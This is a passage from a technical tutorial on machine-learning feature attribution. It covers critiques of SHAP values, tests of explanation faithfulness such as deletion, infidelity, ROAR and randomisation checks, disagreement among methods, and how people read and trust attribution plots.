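This objection does not apply to a second example, whose outputs are real quantities. A regression model with two binary features outputs 1 if $x_1 = 1$. If $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 1.5 when $x_2 = 1$ and −0.5 when $x_2 = 0$. At (1, 1), $x_1$ raises the average output from 0.75 to 1 if it is added first and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if it is added second. These changes cancel, so $x_1$ gets an attribution of 0, while $x_2$ gets 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues also construct a continuous model with a limited rate of change in which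 the relevant feature gets 0 and the irrelevant one gets ½, so sudden jumps in the output are not the cause either.

These examples prove that such rankings can occur but not that they are common. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, write that Shapley values "will necessarily yield provably misleading information", but they demonstrate only that this happens for some classifiers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) notes that the earlier experimental evidence came from going through all possible functions, which is feasible for only a few features. Létoffé and colleagues want the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP to be reassessed. Reassessment is reasonable if a conclusion depends on a feature having no influence, or on one feature outranking another, but the examples don't show that any particular published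 result is wrong.

### Whether relevance is the right standard

An input can have a nonzero SHAP value even when it is logically irrelevant to the prediction. For example, if a model computes (1 OR 0) and all four input pairs are equally likely, the first input has a SHAP value of ⅜ and the second has −⅛. The first input guarantees the result, so the second is irrelevant, and a measure of logical relevance would give it zero. SHAP gives it a negative value because it compares the input values with other possible ones, and knowing only that the second input is 0 lowers the chance of a 1 from ¾ to ½. The second input would also decide the outcome if the first changed to 0. A rejected applicant who wants to know what to change needs to know which values guarantee the rejection, and an attribution like −⅛ could lead them to change the wrong thing.

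Relevance has drawbacks too. It is a yes-or-no property, so a feature that can change a decision in only one rare combination of values counts the same as one that matters for everybody. The guarantee must also hold for every combination of values, including impossible ones such as a two-metre person who weighs 40 kilograms.

Létoffé and colleagues propose to keep the Shapley formula but change the value function:

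$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For regression, "the prediction" means any output within a chosen distance of the original. In the four-class example, a coalition has value 1 exactly when it contains $x_1$, so the attributions are (1, 0, 0). A feature's attribution is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. Renaming the classes does not change the attributions.

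The repair loses information that SHAP values contain. The new attributions always add up to 1 and are never negative, so they don't show how far a prediction is from the average or which features raised it. They give each input ½ for both (1 OR 1) and (1 AND 1), whereas SHAP gives each input ⅛ for OR and ⅜ for AND. They are useful for identifying which features guarantee a decision, but they can't replace SHAP values for explaining a score.

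Attributions based on which features guarantee the prediction are also hard to compute. Fast methods can check whether a set of features guarantees the prediction for some types of model, such as decision trees, but for complex models the check can take far too long. For those models, the software, nuSHAP, checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs, which may be the training data. This can fail badly with continuous features. If no other applicant in the data has exactly the same income, nothing in the sample contradicts the claim that income alone guarantees the decision. If the same holds for every feature, they all get equal attributions, as they did when exact matching was used for conditional SHAP values.

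Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP by giving nuSHAP the same samples that SHAP had drawn. They scored the agreement between the two tools' top five features from 0 to 1, with the most weight on the highest ranks. Average agreement was 0.84 on the iris data, 0.70 on an artificial data set, 0.37 on census income, 0.05 on an insurance data set and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which fits the digits but not the iris data. The two tools calculate different quantities, so low agreement shows that the choice between them matters but not which is better.

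### Dropping features with small SHAP values

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over a data set and discard the features with the smallest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature can matter even if its SHAP value is zero for every input that occurs. Their example is a model on ring-shaped data, but four points are enough to see the problem. Let the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) be equally likely, and let the model be

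$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1\,(1 - 4x_2^2)$$

| Input | Prediction | SHAP value of $x_1$ | SHAP value of $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On all four inputs, the prediction is simply $x_1$. Without $x_1$ we couldn't tell the first two inputs apart, yet its marginal SHAP value is always zero. At (1, 0), adding $x_1$ first lowers the average output from 0 to −1, because half of the reference rows have $x_2 = \pm1$ and the model outputs −3 when $x_1$ is set to 1 in those rows. Adding $x_1$ second raises the output from 0 to 1. The two contributions cancel only because of the model's outputs at points such as (1, 1), which never occur in the data.

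Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore propose explaining those points too. They shuffle each column separately, which breaks all correlations between features, and then compute SHAP values on the shuffled rows. In the example, the shuffled data include (1, 1), where $x_1$ has a SHAP value of −2. The average absolute SHAP value is ½ for both features, so nobody would drop $x_1$.

A feature's SHAP value is zero for every input that shuffling can produce if and only if the model ignores the feature on all of those inputs. A SHAP value is the weighted average worth of coalitions with the feature minus that of coalitions without it. The second average never depends on the feature's value, so if the difference is always zero, the first doesn't either. The hard part of the proof is to show that the first average completely determines the model, so if that average doesn't depend on the feature,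 neither does the model.

Exact zeros are rare in practice, but a version of the result also holds for small values. If a model has $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most $\varepsilon$, then some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\varepsilon$. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, even if its estimates are far from the true SHAP values.

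The bound is too loose for most decisions about which features to keep. With 20 features and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, it allows a mean squared error of 0.4, but always predicting ½ gives an error of at most 0.25. To guarantee a typical error of 0.1 (a mean squared error of 0.01), the average SHAP value would have to be below 0.000025. The bound also applies to the shuffled data, and the error on real inputs could be larger if they make up only a small part of the shuffled distribution.

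Shuffling can also lead an analyst to keep features that could be removed. If two columns are always equal and the model uses only the first, a new model could use the second instead. After shuffling, the columns differ and the first looks indispensable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for removing features, and they offer the shuffling step to people who already use SHAP for this. If retraining is practical, an analyst can retrain the model without the feature and compare the two models' accuracy on held-out data, which also shows whether other features can replace it.

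## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Some tests of faithfulness change the input and check whether the output responds as the attributions imply. Others change the model, or use a model whose correct attributions we already know. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) writes eight common criteria in one notation, which the formulas here follow. In this notation, $s(x)$ is the model's score for the output we want to explain, such as the probability of the predicted class. We write $x^{\setminus S}$ for the input with the features in $S$ removed, and $x^S$ for the input with only those features kept.

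### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test removes features one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and records the score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts from an empty input, such as a blurred image, and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is better. A related measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drops in the score over the first $L$ steps:

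$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k})\bigr]$$

Here $S_k$ contains the $k$ features with the highest attributions. The model $x_1x_2 + x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with zeros for missing features, gives these curves:

| Order | Deletion | Average | Insertion | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_3, x_2$ | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.75 |
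| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.75 |

The Shapley values (½, ½, 1) put $x_3$ first. That order scores better than the one below on the insertion test but the same on the deletion test, because deleting $x_1$ removes the whole product. Both tests use only the order of the attributions, so multiplying the attribution of $x_3$ by 100 would change nothing in the table.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced for text in 2020, test a selected set of features $R$:

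$$\mathrm{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \mathrm{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important features should lower the score. Sufficiency should be low, because those features alone should nearly reproduce it. The two can give opposite verdicts on the same attributions. With zeros for missing inputs, the Shapley values are ½ and ½ for both (1 OR 1) and (1 AND 1). Suppose we test only the top feature, choosing either one because they are tied:

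| Model | Shapley values | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OR | ½, ½ | 0 (worst) | 0 (best) |
| AND | ½, ½ | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |

Suppose a model computes the OR of two inputs, both equal to 1. Shapley values correctly credit both inputs, but deleting either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so the deletion test gives the top feature a score of zero. Testing sets of several sizes helps, because deleting both inputs lowers the output by 1.

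*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for attribution methods on tabular data, includes two tests that add random noise to features instead of removing them. The prediction gap on important features (PGI) is the average absolute change in the score when noise is added to the top $k$ features. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) is the same average when noise is added to the remaining features, and it should be small.

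Adding noise tests how sensitive the model is near the input, which SHAP doesn't measure. In the earlier house-price model, a 20-year-old house of average size gets an attribution of 10 for its age and 0 for its floor area, but one more square metre changes the predicted price twice as much as one more year. If the noise is as large in years as in square metres, PGI is worse for age, SHAP's top feature, than for floor area, even though the SHAP values are exact.

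### Predicting the size of a change

Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues, also tests the sizes of the attributions. It subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input and compares the actual change in the score with the change that the attributions predict:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = E\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

A lower score is better. The formula multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature, so it needs attributions per unit of the feature. If a house is 20 square metres larger than average and its floor area has a SHAP value of 40, using that value directly predicts that shrinking the house to average size would lower the price by $40 \times 20 = 800$, when the real drop is 40. We therefore first divide the SHAP value by the feature's distance from its reference, which gives the coefficient, $40 / 20 = 2$.

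The choice of perturbations also determines which attributions have the lowest infidelity. For (1 OR 1), if we remove one input at a time, the best attributions are (0, 0). If we remove the first input, the second or both, with equal probability, the best are (⅓, ⅓), with an infidelity of 1/9 compared with 1/6 for the Shapley values. If we choose the inputs to remove with the weights of the Shapley kernel and require completeness, the Shapley values always have the lowest infidelity, because KernelSHAP minimises exactly this error, so a low infidelity is not independent evidence for SHAP.

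Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of inputs of a fixed size and correlates the drops in the model's score with the sums of the removed attributions. The units don't have to match across the whole list, but attributions that are all ten times too large still get a correlation of 1. For (1 OR 1) with sets of one input, every drop is zero, so the correlation is undefined.

### Retraining after removal

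Removing features can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it.

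They therefore proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and compare the results with random removal.

Removing the features that a good attribution method ranks highest should lower accuracy faster than removing features at random. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods, but not SHAP or LIME, on three image collections and trained five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive signals) all did worse than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image,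 and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over such copies, did far better.

Squaring the attributions, without averaging, raised the three basic methods slightly above random. Squaring matters most when some values are negative, so these methods probably failed partly because they ranked strongly negative pixels last.

ROAR measures what the data still contain after the removal, which can differ from what the original model used. If two columns are identical and the model uses only the first, marginal SHAP values correctly give all the credit to the first. But a model retrained without that column can use the second and lose no accuracy, so ROAR gives the correct attributions the worst possible score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the problem of redundant inputs and suggest testing several levels of removal, since accuracy should drop suddenly once every copy is gone.

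Hooker and colleagues' own check on artificial data shows the same difference. Only four of the 16 features were related to the label. When they removed the other 12 first, the accuracy of a fixed linear model fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until they began removing the four. They conclude that the test without retraining is wrong, but it correctly showed that the fixed model depended on those 12 features. All 16 features contained a shared noise term, and a least-squares model uses the 12 unrelated features to cancel it, just as the blood-pressure model used age. ROAR correctly showed that the label could be predicted equally well without them.

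Later work found that ROAR favours smooth attribution maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested DeepSHAP with ROAR on small photographs. For DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were gone. Methods with smoother maps did much better, and blurring the paper's own maps brought their results level with the best. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a related test called ROAD are persistently biased towards blurry attributions.

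A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can fill in scattered missing pixels but not a whole missing region. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a method marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped patch that the new network can learn to recognise. A ROAR result for images therefore needs a control with equally smooth maps that don't depend on the model.

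### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed the simpler requirement that attributions should change when the model does. Their main test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compares the new attributions with the old ones. A second test trains a network on shuffled labels. The network memorises them, with over 95% accuracy on the training data, but does no better than guessing on new images. If its attributions resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels, the attributions can't explain anything about how images relate to labels.

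One way to test an attribution method is to randomize the network's weights and see whether the method's maps change. Gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, passed this test. Guided backpropagation and a version of GradCAM that includes it failed. Their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

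The result for Integrated Gradients and for gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. The rank correlation between the original and new attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized when signs were included, but it stayed high with absolute values, and the outline of a bird remained visible. A linear model with four pixels shows why. For pixels (0, 0, 1, 10), the weights (2, −1, 3, −1) give attributions of (0, 0, 3, −10), and the weights (1, 4, −2, 1) give (0, 0, −2, 10). The signs are opposite, but a heat map that shows only sizes looks almost the same because the sizes depend mostly on the pixel values.

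SHAP and LIME weren't part of this study either. DeepSHAP with a black reference image can have the same problem, since the DeepLIFT rules behind it reduce to gradient times input in some simple networks. Methods that use only the model's outputs will normally pass because random weights produce different outputs, so for them the test mainly detects software errors. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which proposes a method based on Shapley values, randomised all the weights of a small network, and every method in its comparison passed.

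A method can also fail the test because of the images used, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out. If a picture contains only one object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. The paper therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation then both highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so both passed.

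Passing the test is weak evidence that an attribution is faithful. A method that used the model's weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass, although its attributions would be meaningless.

### Models with a known answer

If we know the correct attributions, we can measure the error directly. Many benchmarks try to provide them by generating artificial data in which only certain features affect the label. Agarwal and colleagues explain that a model trained on such data may not use those features. If the label depends on features A and B, but C and D are correlated with them, a model can be accurate while using only C and D. An attribution method that correctly reports this would score badly, because the benchmark treats A and B as the correct answer.

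Agarwal and colleagues built a generator that creates well-separated clusters of points. Within each cluster the features are independent, and a random list of zeros and ones determines which of them affect the label. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data will rely on the features these lists select. This solves the problem of C and D, but only by removing the correlations that make real data difficult.

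The lists also don't match what SHAP measures if the reference data come from every cluster. Suppose $x_1$ is near 0 in one cluster and near 10 in the other, while $x_2$ decides the label in the first and $x_3$ in the second. The lists give $x_1$ a zero in both clusters, but the model may need $x_1$ to select the rule, and SHAP would correctly give it credit. Taking the reference rows from the same cluster as the input avoids this mismatch.

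The same care is needed with a model whose formula we know. A logistic regression's coefficients are the correct gradient attributions, but SHAP multiplies each coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean. A benchmark that scored both methods against the coefficients would therefore favour gradients.

### When methods disagree

People often run several methods and look for agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always compared several methods, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

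Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six measures. Suppose one method gives income −0.4, debt 0.3 and age 0.2, and another gives debt 0.5, income −0.3 and age −0.1:

| Measure | What it calculates | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ features that both lists contain | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both lists contain with the same sign | 2/3 |
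| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 2/3 |

They applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news articles and photographs. On COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On the news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, agreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

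Some of these figures need a comparison with chance. COMPAS has seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and feature agreement can't fall below 0.6. Random rankings would average 0.71. The somewhat higher feature agreement that Krishna and colleagues report for COMPAS is hard to interpret without that baseline.

Sampling error can't explain KernelSHAP's disagreements on COMPAS, because Krishna and colleagues used all 128 coalitions. It may have contributed to the disagreements on the news articles, where they used 500 coalitions for texts of about 44 words, or about 11 per word. That is well below the 40 suggested earlier, but they found that larger samples didn't change the attributions much.

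They suggest that more complex models may lead methods to produce "differently false explanations". But methods can also disagree because they measure different things. In the house-price model, for example, age has a negative gradient but a positive SHAP value for a newer house, and both are correct.

Participants in a second study had no reliable way to resolve such conflicts. Shown pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7.0%. They often said they chose a method because it had better theory, was newer or gave a result that matched their intuition. The paper's headline figure, that 86% relied on arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, represents 12 of only 14 respondents. The other two proposed using a measure such as fidelity.

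*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree on them. This may reduce confusion for users, but it changes the model and doesn't show that the attributions the methods agree on are correct. In the GPT-2 study, for example, the methods agreed well with one another but poorly with the measured effects.

### When criteria disagree

Faithfulness tests can't settle disagreements between attribution methods if the tests also disagree with each other. Shanklin and colleagues cite work by Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychology and found that common measures of fidelity don't measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues explain why these measures differ and how to choose among them.

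They describe each criterion by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in the score supports the explanation, and how to combine the comparisons. Their eight criteria fall into three groups.

| What a good score requires | Criteria |
| --- | --- |
| The attributions predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Changing the top features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
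| The top features alone support the score, or changing the others leaves it alone | Sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

ROAR falls outside this scheme because it changes the model.

To prove that different criteria can rank the same attributions in opposite orders, Shanklin and colleagues build a model with four inputs and a score of 20. They compare three lists of attributions, using the top two features of each to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

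| Attributions | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different list scores best on each criterion. None of the three lists adds up to 20, so none could be a set of Shapley values for this model with a zero reference, and the paper has no experiments showing how often such reversals occur with real methods. But the OR and AND models show that even exact Shapley values can score best on one criterion and worst on another.

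Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria share a general idea of accuracy but define it differently. A list of important features can't be accurate or inaccurate until we specify what it means. A reader may take it to mean that the prediction would change without those features, or that those features are enough to produce it. On this view, no single criterion is correct, and we should choose one that suits how readers will use the explanation. Some conflicts still come from measurement error. For instance, when random removal cuts accuracy to 0.5%, damage to the images is at least part of the cause. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, such as the replacement values, could count as either a source of measurement error or a difference in definition.

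Shanklin and colleagues suggest three grounds for choosing a criterion: what the explanation is about, what purpose it serves, and what the rules require. They apply these to the notices US lenders must send rejected applicants, stating the main reasons for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons with Shapley values. Their procedure groups related features into factors, compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, and names the factors with the largest attributions. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this amounts to choosing the notice that scores best on a variant of faithfulness correlation, with comparisons weighted by the Shapley kernel.

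All three grounds support using a reference close to the approval threshold. The lender has to explain in the notice why it didn't approve the loan, official guidance gives, as one example, a comparison with applicants who barely passed, and applicants need to know where they fell short. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a stronger applicant, one at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

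The grounds conflict over interactions. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value gives 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give no reason to check it. Applying the earlier criteria to these numbers shows how much depends on the choice:

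| Reasons named | Sum of Shapley values | Drop if the applicant corrects both | Increase from these two alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, credit history | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Credit history, credit use | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Late payments and credit history are the best features to name by comprehensiveness (third column), whereas sufficiency (last column) agrees with the Shapley values. Comprehensiveness seems the more useful measure for an applicant who wants to improve their chances.

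Correcting one factor at a time also runs into the OR problem. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a rule for interactions. Instead, they require a lender that uses Shapley values to explain why dividing joint effects serves the purposes of the notice. Practitioners might hope for more guidance, but this requirement identifies a choice that is built into the software and would otherwise go unnoticed.

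### An order of checks

It makes sense to check the calculation first, because the checks are quick and a badly estimated attribution can look the same as an unfaithful one.

1. Check numerical convergence. Double the number of coalitions or altered copies until the attributions stop changing. Krishna and colleagues measured the change as the distance between successive lists. Going from (0.30, 0.12, −0.05) to (0.29, 0.13, −0.05) is a distance of 0.014. That is small enough if the conclusion depends on the gap between 0.29 and 0.13, but not if it depends on a gap of 0.01.

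2. Repeat the run with several random seeds. Two successive estimates can agree by chance. Keep the model fixed. Retraining it as well would mix variation in the explanation with variation in the model.

3. Change the reference data. First draw another random sample from the same population. If the order of the important features changes, the sample was too small. Then try another reasonable comparison group, such as applicants who barely passed. A change here isn't an error, but it means that the conclusion holds only for the group used.

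4. Plant a feature with a known effect. Add a random column $r$ of zeros and ones, and explain $f(x) + 0.5r$ instead of $f(x)$. The marginal SHAP value of $r$ should be 0.5 times its distance from its average, and the other attributions shouldn't change. To test redundant features, add two such columns and the term $c \times (r_1 \text{ OR } r_2)$. If all four combinations are equally common in the reference data, each column should get $c/8$ when both are 1. None of this requires retraining, and for a tree ensemble the extra term can be one more small tree.

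5. Query the model about the decision at hand. Use the attributions to choose which features to examine, then change those features and run the model again. As Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, notes, people have built models whose attributions look harmless while their behaviour is not, so an audit shouldn't rest on attributions alone. Change features in pairs as well as singly, because single changes miss the OR case. For ten features with one replacement value each, this takes 55 model calls.

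## Presenting and reporting attributions

Most people see attributions in a chart. A waterfall plot explains one prediction. It starts at the average prediction and adds a bar for each feature, each beginning where the last one ended, until it reaches the model's prediction. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) points out that waterfall plots work only for regression and two-class problems, because with more classes every feature has several attributions. A force plot puts the same numbers on a single bar.

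Three other displays cover many predictions at once. A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values ranks features by the average size of their attributions, ignoring their signs. A summary plot, or beeswarm, has a row for each feature and a dot for each case. The dot's position shows the attribution, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low. *XplainAct* (2025), a visualisation tool that includes these plots, orders the rows by mean absolute value. A dependence plot covers one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical.

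### Reading the plots

In the earlier house-price model, in thousands of dollars, each square metre adds 2 and each year of age subtracts 1. The average house has 80 square metres, is 30 years old and gets a prediction of 180. Here are four houses from a newer part of town:

| House | Floor area | Age | Prediction | Attribution of area | Attribution of age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 10 | 240 | +40 | +20 |
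| B | 60 | 10 | 160 | −40 | +20 |
| C | 110 | 20 | 250 | +60 | +10 |
| D | 50 | 20 | 130 | −60 | +10 |
| Mean | 80 | 15 | 195 | 0 | +15 |
| Mean absolute value | | | | 50 | 15 |

Floor area has a mean attribution of zero but by far the largest mean absolute attribution. The signed means explain why these four houses average 195 when the reference average is 180. The whole difference comes from their age. The absolute mean shows which feature moves individual predictions most. Anyone comparing groups, such as two branches of a bank, needs the signed mean as well.

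Each display invites its own mistake:

| Display | Correct | Mistaken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterfall plot for house A | "Compared with the average house, this house's age raises the predicted price by 20." | "Age raises the price, so an older house would cost more." |
| Mean absolute SHAP | "Floor area moves these predictions by 50 on average, up or down." | "Floor area adds 50 to the average prediction." |
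| Summary plot | "Larger houses get higher attributions for floor area." | "Floor area is in the top row, so it matters more than age for every house." |
| Dependence plot for floor area | "The model adds 2 for each extra square metre." | "An extension of one square metre will raise the sale price by 2." |

The mistaken reading of the summary plot doesn't account for houses of average size, which get an attribution of zero for floor area. The last mistake is to confuse the model with the housing market. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists several such misreadings from published applied papers, including the belief that raising a feature by one unit changes the prediction by the size of its attribution. If that were true, an extra square metre would raise the prediction for house A by 40 instead of 2.

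The plots also average out different information, and a waterfall plot hides interactions. For the model $x_1x_2 + x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) with zeros as the reference, the bars, drawn smallest first, take the running total from 0 to ½, then 1, then 2. The model never outputs ½ for any combination of these values, so readers shouldn't treat the intermediate totals as predictions.

A feature's mean absolute attribution does not show how often the feature matters. A feature with an attribution of 50 in one case out of 50 and zero in the rest has a mean of 1, the same as a feature that contributes 1 in every case. A small bar in a plot of these means is therefore a poor reason to ignore a feature, and dropping features by their aggregate SHAP values has other problems too.

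A summary plot shows every attribution but not which dots in different rows belong to the same case. In a dependence plot, interactions appear as vertical scatter, which disappears if the software draws only a smoothed line. Suppose a model multiplies two independent inputs that are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. At either value of the first input, its attribution is ½ in half of the cases and −½ in the other half. The smoothed line is therefore flat at zero, even though the input affects every prediction.

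### Do people understand models better?

In a 2014 experiment, Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave 122 students eight minutes per task to work out from examples what a model did and predict its output for new cases. Each student did one task with examples alone, then one with the feature contributions added. Fifty-six students did the same task twice, so practice could explain their improvement. The other 66 got a different second task, and their errors still ranked significantly lower with the contributions. The second group's result is better evidence, but the contributions always came second, so general practice with this kind of task may have helped.

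Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people choose between models. They showed Amazon Mechanical Turk workers explanations from the two newsgroup classifiers, the original and the one trained without many of the misleading words. Each worker saw explanations of six posts, with six words in each. The worse classifier was more accurate on the newsgroup data, but the explanations led people to choose the better one. People chose best when LIME produced the explanations and SP-LIME picked the posts. Explanations from the greedy method, which removes one word at a time, also worked well, so the result supports showing people influential words more than it supports LIME in particular.

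In a follow-up, workers, who knew nothing about machine learning but knew which words relate to religion, marked words they thought the worse classifier shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words and gave the new versions to other workers, for three rounds in all. Accuracy on the separate collection of web pages rose, and each final classifier took about 11 minutes of human work.

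In the best-known LIME study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The study had no comparison group that saw the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. It also tested only a bad classifier, so it can't show whether explanations would have preserved trust in a good one.

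Professionals can miss faults that a plot displays plainly. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company a model and census data with planted faults. Some used the SHAP package and others used a generalised additive model (GAM), whose parts can be plotted directly. For one fault, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four participants suspected this fault. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six faults, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One GAM user saw the jump at 38 and concluded that it "makes sense" because the plot clearly showed it.

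The plot correctly showed that the model treated 38 as a special age, but the participant used the plot to justify the model instead of checking the data.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds of people rated their model ready for deployment. SHAP users also read their plots less accurately than GAM users did, though the two groups saw different models.

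### Understanding and trust

People who understand an unfair model should trust it less. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested this with 818 people, mostly non-experts. Participants read explanations of seven loan recommendations from a model that favoured men. The table gives average scores for six displays.

| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
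| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| Table of contributions (ELI5) | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Plots of how the output changes with one feature | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| If–then rules (Anchors) | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

Kaufman and colleagues standardised the displays to show the same contributions in the same order, so LIME's first place reflects how it draws attributions, not the attributions themselves. Participants liked LIME's bars for the predicted probabilities and its table of feature values. Some thought SHAP's colours, red for a positive contribution and blue for a negative one, were the wrong way round. Very few found the base value useful, although no attribution makes sense without it.

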